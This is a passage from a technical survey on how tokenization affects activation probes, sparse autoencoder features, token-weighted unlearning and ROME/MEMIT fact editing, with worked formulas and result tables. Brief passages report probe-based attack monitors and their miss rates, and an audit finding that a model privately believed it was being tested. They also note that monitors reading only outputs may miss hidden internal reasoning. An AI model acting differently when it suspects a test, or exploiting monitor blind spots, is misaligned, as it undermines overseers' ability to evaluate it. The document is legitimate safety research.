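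| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The mean almost always missed the attack because the surrounding code diluted it. The maximum wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The rule alone doesn't explain that rate, since another version of the same probe flagged only 7.76% of them. The researchers chose the thresholds for all these probes on short prompts, which makes the maximum especially risky on prompts with many more tokens.

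Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that uses attention within short windows and takes the maximum across them. On long prompts, it performed nearly as well as the probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. It still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Passing the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

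These tests added text rather than splitting the same text into different tokens, so they don't measure the tokenizer's effect directly. But they show that a threshold chosen for one number of tokens can fail badly for another.

### Features that respond to one token

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels, by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each hidden state from a few of them:

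$$h_t \approx c + \sum_i f_i(h_t)\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector and $d_i$ is a learned direction. The number $f_i(h_t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$, and it is zero for most features. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts where its activation is highest. They can then use it as a probe or to label training data. But a feature that seems to represent a concept may respond only to a word that often occurs with the concept.

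Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a strict definition to look for features tied to one token. They listed the 20 tokens that activate each feature most and required the top activation $v_1$ to be well above the second:

$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \geq 0.3$$

The same token, ignoring capitals and leading spaces, also had to fill at least 60% of the list. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 of 294,912 features met both conditions. Only 364 remained when the researchers also required a leading space, which excludes word fragments. So most of the 4,227 features respond to word fragments that the tokenizer produces. Of the 364, 91% were in layer 0, where hidden states are still close to the token embeddings.

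A looser definition gives a much higher number. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens could activate 76% of the features in layer 8 of GPT-2. Many of those features probably respond to other things as well, so the share that are only token detectors is probably lower.

### Why a sparse autoencoder can prefer a cue to a concept

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, offer an explanation based on the cost of using many directions. Suppose that hidden states in reasoning text contain one stable part, such as the effect of the word "wait", and a part of size $b$ that varies across $k-1$ directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. The autoencoder pays a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. The expected squared size of the varying part that it recovers is then at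 most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve's density. If $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the limit is 48% of the varying part for 16 directions and 0.3% for 144. The stable cue lies in a single direction, so it's much easier to keep. This is a simplified model that assumes the autoencoder already has the right directions, but its prediction can be tested.

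The researchers chose features that were more active in reasoning text than in other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, this activated 45–90% of the features. A language model then looked for counterexamples to the remaining features by writing non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the features passed every test.

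The way the researchers chose the features may have contributed to this. They summarized each text by a feature's maximum activation, so a single "wait" could give a long text a high score. The result applies only to individual features. A probe that combines many of them might still detect reasoning, since the varying part is spread over many directions.

### Telling a concept from its tokens

The simplest controls change the wording. A probe for explosives should still detect descriptions that avoid every explosives-related term in its training data, and it should score low on a history lesson that uses those terms. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and their selected probe flagged 6.71% of the short ones.

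Another approach is to ask a language model what a feature's strongest examples have in common. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) counts a feature as a concept only if at least six of ten examples share a meaning and no surface pattern, such as a word or name, explains them. But this method uses only examples where the feature is active, so paraphrases are needed to find the cases the feature misses.

Translating a text changes most of its tokens but keeps its meaning, although names and technical terms may stay the same. If a probe fails on the translation, the probe may have learned English words, or the model may represent the concept poorly in the other language. Asking the model questions about the translated text helps distinguish these explanations.

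The most direct test for dependence on tokens is to split the same string into different tokens. In the toy vocabulary, "lowest" normally contains the token "est". If the model receives the word letter by letter, that token is absent, so a feature tied to it should be inactive. A feature for the meaning of "lowest" should still be active at the final "t", provided that the model has combined the letters into the word. As with translation, researchers should check whether the model can still interpret the text before they attribute a failure to the probe. They should compare both the scores at each position and the combined result, since the worked example shows that the combined result can change even when the scores don't.

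### Turning hidden states into text

Probes can only find concepts chosen in advance, whereas newer tools describe a hidden state in words. The natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a hidden state into a short description, and the other to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards them for accurate reconstruction.

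This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so they need independent checks. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was in a test even though it hadn't said so. The researchers used other methods to corroborate their findings.

Free text isn't limited to single vocabulary entries, as the logit lens is. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses that limit differently. It puts a longer phrase into a prompt, derives a direction from the hidden states that follow it, and ranks that direction alongside the vocabulary entries.

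The choice of position still matters for these tools. A natural language autoencoder describes one hidden state at a time, so its user has to decide which tokens to read. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic uses to read concepts from intermediate layers, averages measurements from many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) found that some positions add a lot of noise. They got better results by grouping similar hidden states and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

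Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may miss more problems as models do more of their reasoning internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

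## Unlearning: which tokens the forgetting loss falls on

Unlike probing, which only detects a concept, unlearning changes the model's weights to remove it. Most unlearning methods do this by making the text in the forget set less probable. Much of that text is ordinary language that the model should keep. Recent methods therefore try to pick out the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge, and the tokenizer affects which ones they pick.

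### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token, and gradient ascent lowers it. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the forgetting loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \,\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight of token $i$. Plain gradient ascent sets every weight to 1. Developers usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, and a coefficient balances the two losses.

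The effect is easiest to see in the output vectors. At position $i$, where the final hidden state is $h_i$, one step reverses the update from ordinary training and scales it by the token's weight:

$$u_{y_i} \leftarrow u_{y_i} - \eta\,\omega_i\,(1-p_i)\,h_i, \qquad u_v \leftarrow u_v + \eta\,\omega_i\,p_v\,h_i \quad (v \neq y_i)$$

Gradient ascent makes the token in the forget set, which has probability $p_i$, less likely and every alternative $v$ more likely, in proportion to the probability $v$ already had. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example "Harry Potter's two best friends are", after which Llama 2 is almost certain to write "Ron" or "Hermione". If the forget set contains "Ron" at that position, most of the probability that "Ron" loses moves to "Hermione".

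The loss also has no lower limit. As $p_i$ falls towards zero, the factor $1-p_i$ rises towards 1, so the push is strongest on tokens that the model has already forgotten.

### Why equal weights damage ordinary language

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) discusses the answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." The fact to forget is "Love Inspired". If the forgetting loss weights every token equally, it also teaches the model not to write "of" after "genre", while the retain loss teaches it to keep writing such phrases. Eldan and Russinovich describe a similar case, in which a character says "My name is" and the next word is "Harry". Lowering the probability of "Harry" there mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is".

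Splitting a name into several tokens creates another problem, because pieces such as "el" and "or" also occur in many other words, and each piece has the same output vector in all of them. The formula above suggests that forgetting the name will affect these other words most where the model's hidden state is similar to its state when predicting the name.

### Negative preference optimization

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses the missing lower limit. It adapts a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, but keeps only the unwanted answer. Its loss compares the model being changed with a frozen copy of the original:

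$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right), \qquad r = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound with making training more stable. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient of plain gradient ascent, multiplied by

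$$W = \frac{2\,P^{\beta}}{P^{\beta} + P_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ and $P_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities for the whole answer. $W$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The price is weaker removal: *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured a larger effect on the targeted data for gradient ascent.

$W$ is the same for every token in an answer, so this method slows the damage to common words without distinguishing them from the tokens that state the fact. $W$ also depends on segmentation, and the method slows down sooner on answers with more tokens. If $\beta = 0.5$ and training has halved the probability of every token, $W$ is 0.67 for a two-token answer and 0.30 for a five-token answer.

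### "Who's Harry Potter"

Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B by training it to predict a plausible alternative to each word that would reveal that knowledge. They created the alternatives in two ways.

First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more likely to continue any text with Harry Potter material. They then lowered the score of each vocabulary entry that had gained from this training:

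$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Suppose "Ron" scores 8 in the original model and 10 in the copy, while "her" scores 7 and 6.5. With $\alpha = 1$, "Ron" falls to 6 and "her" becomes the top prediction.

Second, the researchers had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its predictions as further alternatives. Finally, they trained the model to make the generic predictions when given the original text.

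The tokenizer made this harder. Llama 2 tokenizes "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it. A term and its replacement can also have different numbers of tokens ("Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy"), so the researchers had to track which positions in the two texts corresponded. In their sample of the training data, the target for the first token of "Ravenclaw" is "the". This discourages the model from starting the name, but if a prompt already contains the first token, the model could still complete it.

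After about one GPU-hour of training, the model generated text in which Harry's best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 points. But *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that removing Harry Potter is harder than the original paper reported, and later tests by other researchers also found remaining knowledge.

### TOFU and its metrics

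Nobody knows exactly how a Llama model trained without any Harry Potter text would answer, so it is hard to tell whether unlearning has succeeded. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200, try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto standard test for unlearning in language models.

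One metric is the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, normalized by the number of tokens $|a|$:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

The truth ratio divides the average of this value over several wrong answers by its value for a paraphrase of the right one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the difference is not statistically significant. Model utility combines several scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

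The normalization makes the answer probability depend on how the tokenizer splits the answer. If a model gives a string a probability of 0.0001, the score is $0.0001^{1/2} = 0.01$ when the string has two tokens and $0.0001^{1/5} \approx 0.16$ when it has five. The truth ratio has the same problem. If the right answer has five tokens, each wrong answer has two, and all the strings are equally probable, the ratio is 0.06 instead of 1.

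TOFU's answers are usually full sentences, so a few extra tokens have a smaller effect on their length-normalized probability. A string with a probability of $10^{-9}$ scores 0.50 when split into 30 tokens and 0.53 when split into 33. Forget quality also compares two models with the same tokenizer, so their token counts match. Comparing answer probabilities between models with different tokenizers is riskier.

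Later studies often add extraction strength. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) defines it as $1 - k/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $k$ is how many of them a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If a model can finish a name from its first token, the score is 0.8 for a five-token name and 0.5 for a two-token name.

### Entropy-guided weighting

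Koh and colleagues (April 2026) choose the weights by how uncertain the model is. Their method has three steps:

1. At each position in the answer, calculate the entropy of the model's prediction over the whole vocabulary, $H_i = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$.
2. Set the weight to $\omega_i = n H_i / \sum_j H_j$, so that the weights in an answer of $n$ tokens add up to $n$.
3. Apply these weights to the gradient-ascent loss, and recalculate them as the model changes.

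The idea is that "the" or "of" is often easy to predict, while a name or a job has many plausible alternatives. The table shows results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors. Each cell gives the forget quality, followed by the loss in model utility.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.002; 4.3% | 0.09; 6.6% | 0.32; 3.5% |
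| Llama 3.2 3B | below 0.001; 4.4% | 0.08; 4.3% | 0.47; 3.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | below 0.001; 1.3% | 0.47; 6.3% | 0.01; 1.8% |

Entropy weighting worked best on the two smaller models but missed the 0.05 threshold on the largest. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, entropy weighting lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's biology accuracy from 53.0% to 36.5%, compared with 39.8% for gradient ascent. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 45.0% to about 35%, because the researchers tuned every method to roughly that level for a fair comparison.

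Entropy ranked answer-bearing tokens above the rest with an AUROC at least 0.06 higher than that of any other weighting. The best weight based only on the correct token's probability reached 0.66. However, entropy's AUROC was only 0.58 when the answer-bearing phrases were chosen by a model rather than taken from existing labels. The existing labels also have problems with word pieces. In one answer, the script that matched them to the text marked "ther" and "the" instead of "father" and "mother".

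### A name in five pieces

Suppose the answer is the invented surname "Velmorand", which the tokenizer splits into "V", "el", "m", "or" and "and". The model gives "V" a probability of 0.2 and eight other tokens 0.1 each. At each step after "V", it gives the next piece of the name 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01.

| Piece | Probability | Prediction loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Entropy weight |
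|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.12 | 4.53 |
| el | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| m | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| or | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| and | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.12 |

The first piece accounts for 98% of the prediction loss and 91% of the entropy. Each of the last four pieces has an entropy of 0.081 bits. An "of" predicted with the same certainty would have the same entropy, so the rule gives these pieces of the name the same weight as filler. The pattern is the same in models that have memorized the name more thoroughly. If "V" has a probability of 0.9, each later piece has a probability of 0.999, and every piece has one alternative, "V" still gets 91% of the weight.

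Suppose that unlearning lowers the probability of "V" from 0.2 to 0.001 but doesn't change the probabilities of the later pieces. The model will rarely start the name, but if a prompt supplies the "V", the model completes the name with a probability of $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$. A spelling in another script starts with a different token, so unlearning may not suppress it either. The name becomes 200 times less likely, but TOFU's normalized answer probability falls only from 0.72 to 0.25.

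Whether this is a failure depends on the word. A model that never saw the forget set would still complete "Opt" as "Optometrist" in a sentence about jobs, so unlearning should leave the later pieces of that word alone. But it wouldn't complete "V" as "Velmorand". The later pieces of both words have low entropy, so an entropy rule can't distinguish predictions that come from general language from those that come from the unwanted knowledge.

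This conclusion comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. The closest evidence is an answer in which Koh and colleagues' method emphasizes "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist". They interpret these pieces as the meaningful roots of the words, but based on the calculation, the method may emphasize them just because they come first. Koh and colleagues also report that their unlearned 1B model gave answer-bearing tokens an average probability of 0.415, the same as the model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. That average mixes first and later pieces, so we can't tell from it whether the later pieces of names stayed too predictable.

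### Attribution-based selection

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters* (May), look for answer tokens that depend on the details in the question:

1. Mask all nouns in the question.
2. For each answer token, measure how much its log-probability changes as a result.
3. Scale this change and the token's entropy to between 0 and 1, and combine them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.
4. Apply the forgetting loss only to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. (A second version gives all tokens smoothly varying weights.)

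The change in log-probability can identify a memorized fact even when the model is so certain that the entropy is low. But it probably doesn't solve the problem with later pieces, because the earlier pieces of the answer stay visible. If masking lowers the probability of "V" from 0.2 to 0.01, the change is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. If the probability of "el" only falls from 0.99 to 0.95, because "V" is still visible, the change is 0.04. The 20% limit also applies to tokens, not words, so a 20-token answer has room for only four of the name's five pieces.

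Wu and Zhou added their selection to four existing methods. The table shows some results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors, measured by extraction strength (lower is better for the forget set) and model utility.

| Model and method | Forget set | Retain set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, negative preference optimization | 0.214 | 0.471 | 0.601 |
| The same with token selection | 0.082 | 0.658 | 0.609 |
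| Qwen3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.174 | 0.454 | 0.573 |
| The same with token selection | 0.121 | 0.662 | 0.634 |

With negative preference optimization on WMDP, selecting tokens instead of using them all lowered Qwen3 8B's biology accuracy only from 42.6% to 40.8%, but raised its MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6%. Selecting 10% of tokens removed too little knowledge, and selecting 60% gave results close to using them all. Wu and Zhou didn't test whether attackers could recover the knowledge, which they consider a particular risk when the loss falls on so few tokens.

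### Learned token importance

Yüce and colleagues (June 2026) define the right tokens by their effect on the retain set. If a model can forget a token without getting worse at the retain set, the token belongs to the unwanted knowledge. Testing every token separately would be far too expensive, so their method learns the weights during unlearning:

1. A linear scorer reads the hidden state at each token and returns a weight between 0 and 1. All weights start at 0.5.
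2. With the scorer fixed, the model trains on the retain loss and the weighted forgetting loss.
3. With the model fixed, the scorer trains on the same losses. Two penalties push its weights towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a chosen level.
4. These updates alternate, with one scorer update for every five model updates.

An idealized version of the method provably finds exactly the right tokens if those tokens separate cleanly from ordinary language and developers know what share of the text they make up. In practice, the scorer could find the answer tokens when the model had never seen them but not when the model had fully memorized them, which is why the scorer and the model have to change together.

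This scorer doesn't depend directly on entropy, so it could give high weights to "el", "m", "or" and "and". It might even favour later pieces, since the whole name is available only at the last one, which is also where some fact-editing methods intervene. But Yüce and colleagues don't compare weights within names.

To measure forgetting, they paraphrase each question several ways, ask it with and without other questions and answers in the prompt, and use GPT-5.4 mini to grade the most revealing response. Its grades agreed with those of human annotators about 96% of the time. The overall score is the percentage reduction in this grade minus the percentage loss on the retain set. On Llama 3.1 8B with 20 TOFU authors, the learned weights scored 91.7 and negative preference optimization scored 43.0. RMU, which changes hidden states instead of token probabilities, scored 85.9. On RWKU, a test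 about real public figures, learned weights raised the score of negative preference optimization from 8.5 to 18.9, but their best version reached 58.7.

### Good weights need a good loss

Yüce and colleagues also tested different weights with two forgetting losses on Llama 3.2 1B. The saturated loss, $p^\beta \log p$, pushes less strongly on a token as the model forgets it. The table shows the same overall score for 20 TOFU authors.

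| Token weights | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Entropy | 39.4 | not tested |
| Learned | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

With gradient ascent, even correct labels did no better than equal weights with a saturated loss. This explains why entropy weights could match the correct labels there, although their AUROC for finding the right tokens was only about 0.67, versus 0.75 for the learned weights. The full method scored 78.1 by also using each learned weight inside the exponent $\beta$, which reduces the loss's effect on uncertain tokens.

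These results come from single runs. The learned weights also need enough examples. When the 1B model had to forget only two authors, the learned weights scored 29.5, while a method that trains the model to prefer a substitute answer scored 72.2. A request to remove one private person's data is closer to forgetting two authors than to forgetting 20.

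## Editing a fact at the last token of a name

Unlearning with a forgetting loss takes many training steps. To change a single fact, a developer can instead calculate an update to a few weight matrices and apply it directly. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, write the new fact into feed-forward layers at the last token of a name, where the model has combined the name's pieces. The tokenizer affects which token comes last and what vector the model computes there, so an edit can work for one form of a name and fail for another.

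### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that a model uses to recall a fact. It needs three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens. The model usually stops predicting "Seattle".
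3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures that state's effect.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

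The decisive token, the last one in the name, can look meaningless on its own. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Space Needle", which the tokenizer cuts into "Space", "Need" and "le".

### ROME's update

The feed-forward part of each layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a longer vector $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the output $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the name and $Wk$ is a value that contains facts about the thing named. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) adds a new key-value pair to $W$ in three steps.

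1. **Key.** The model reads the name $s$ after 50 random openings $x_j$, each 2 to 10 tokens long. ROME averages the keys at the name's last token, because each one depends on the text before it:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

2. **Value.** Gradient descent finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
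3. **Update.** ROME changes the matrix so that the new key gives the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Of all the changes that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, this one alters the values of the existing keys least.

### How far an edit reaches

Multiplying both sides of the update by the key $k$ of some other input gives the change in the layer's output for that input:

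$$\hat Wk - Wk = \beta(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The term in brackets is the intended change, and $\beta$ is the overlap between the two keys, which equals 1 when $k = k_*$. For example, if keys had only two numbers and $C$ were the identity matrix, $k_* = (3, 4)$ and $k = (2, 1)$ would have an overlap of (3·2 + 4·1) / (3² + 4²) = 10/25 = 0.4, so the input with key $k$ would get 40% of the intended change. In a real model, $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which keys commonly vary.

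A small difference between keys can decide which answer the model gives, so an overlap of 0.4 doesn't mean that the edit works 40% of the time. Suppose the old answer's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is 3 higher than the new answer's, and the full edit puts the new answer 5 ahead, a shift of 8. If the later layers pass the change on proportionally, the new answer wins when the overlap is above 3/8 = 0.375. At 0.4, it gets 55% of the probability that the two answers share, and at 0.3 it gets 35%.

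A larger change would make the edit work at lower overlaps, but it would also affect more unrelated inputs. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 2, the key for "Michael Jordan" overlaps strongly with the key at the end of a passage about another basketball player, Kobe Bryant. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPT-J, five editing methods disturbed an average of 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. Facts whose keys were closer to the edited fact's key were disturbed more often, though this is only a correlation.

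Other facts about the same name are especially vulnerable to the edit. In "Michael Jordan was born in", the model computes the key at "Jordan" before it reads "was born in", so the key is the same as for a sentence about his sport. Only the choice of $v_*$ can then prevent an edit to one fact from changing the other.

### MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts with MEMIT. It spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), and each layer supplies an equal share of what is still missing. In each layer, it solves for all the new facts together:

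$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ contains the changes they should produce, and $C_0$ replaces $C$. For a single edit in one layer, another input gets the same fraction $\beta$ of the edited key's change as under ROME. With many edits, the other input gets a weighted mixture of the edits' changes.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, which had to make the edits one after another.

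### A test from a programming error

ROME's original code used the averaged key in one part of the update and the key of the name without an opening in another. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed why this was harmless for most names but disastrous for a few. When a name was a single token at the start of the prompt, its key hardly overlapped with the averaged one. The denominator of the update, typically 9.60 in GPT-2 XL, fell to 0.04, making the update so large that one edit ruined the model.

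Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but edits to these names then worked only 5.19% of the time. The success rate rose to 100% when the researchers put random text before the name in the test prompt. The name and the edit were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the key.

Llama 3 and Mistral avoided the collapse because their tokenizers add a special token at the start of every input, so a name never comes first. They also collapsed when the researchers removed that token. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports the same programming error and finds that edits that use an averaged key consistently generalize better but take effect slightly less often on the original prompt.

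### Aliases, misspellings and other segmentations

An alias or a misspelling usually has different tokens from the name used in the edit, and often a different last token. Segmenting the same string differently can also change the last token. The model may still link all these forms to the same entity, but whether the edit applies to them depends on how similar their keys are to the original name's key at the edited layer.

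The number of tokens in a name may also matter. ROME typically edits layer 5 of Llama 2 7B, and Busigin and Pinter found that this model takes until about layer 6 to mostly rebuild six-token words. If a name is split into many tokens, ROME may therefore edit a layer where the model has not finished combining them.

Yan and colleagues measured the overlap in Llama 2 for 100 facts. It was mostly below 0.4 for rephrased names, such as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", and for names with their tokens in a different order. With 512 tokens of unrelated text added to the prompt, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. They then tested how often edits worked on 400 other facts:

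| Method | Original prompt | Unrelated text added | Rephrased name | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 89.8% | 61.0% | 13.0% |
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 30.0% |

Edits survived best in the condition where the keys changed least. Shuffling changes the string as well as the tokens, so it doesn't test segmentation invariance. The researchers also trained a small adapter that moves the keys for different forms of a name closer together. With this adapter, ROME's success on rephrasings not seen in training rose from 62.6% to 75.5%.

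The standard test for aliases comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, ran it on 120 edits:

| Model and method | Original name | Aliases | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99% | 73% | 53% |
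| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 98% | 79% | 41% |

The last column covers other facts about the same subject, and its low values fit the argument that these facts share the edited key.

Some of the alias failures may not result from editing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that unedited models can answer a question correctly when it uses one form of a name and wrongly when it uses another. Abbreviations such as "NYT" for "The New York Times" were especially difficult. A fair test would therefore use only aliases for which the model gave the old answer before the edit.

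Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that, after editing or localized unlearning, an average of 38.6% of alternative ways of splitting the same prompt into tokens brought back the original answer. They also found that broader updates reduced this but harmed nearby knowledge.

### Changed wording and context

ROME did much better in early tests on paraphrases, but these kept the exact name, so they couldn't reveal a problem with aliases. In GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts, though the new answer didn't have to be the model's top prediction. When Yan and colleagues required that in Llama 2, ROME succeeded on 63.8% of paraphrases.

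Benchmarks also contain few long answers. In CounterFact, the set of false facts that many of these studies use, about 98% of the new answers are a single token for Llama 3, according to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026). Park and Jo found that longer answers make editing less reliable, especially in diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in several steps instead of writing from left to right.

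Earlier text in a conversation can also bring back the old fact. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's output contained the new answer and not the old one.

| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | Their method |
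|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Related to the name | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Contains the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |

The CoRE method computes the edit with more distracting openings and penalizes differences between the hidden states that follow each one. It helps most when the context is distracting, but the edit still fails almost half the time after a sentence that contains the old answer.

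A mismatch between keys probably doesn't explain all of these failures. When the model predicts the answer, it also attends directly to words in the earlier sentence. In one example, after an edit that changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a question about the iPhone caused the model to return to "Apple". ROME and MEMIT add a change that outweighs the old fact in one place, but the model can still retrieve that fact by other routes.

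### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested edits at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the name and generalized best in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. This seemed to confirm that the model stores facts there.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no relationship between them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). But for each layer, the researchers used the strongest tracing effect at any token, so their result is about the choice of layer and isn't evidence against editing at the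 last token.

Newer studies also find that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing one well-chosen layer for a whole dataset works nearly as well as finding the best layer for each fact. The gap was unusually large for GPT-2 XL on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 0.83 and the best layer for each fact scored 0.89. The fixed layer still beat the layer chosen by tracing, which scored 0.69.

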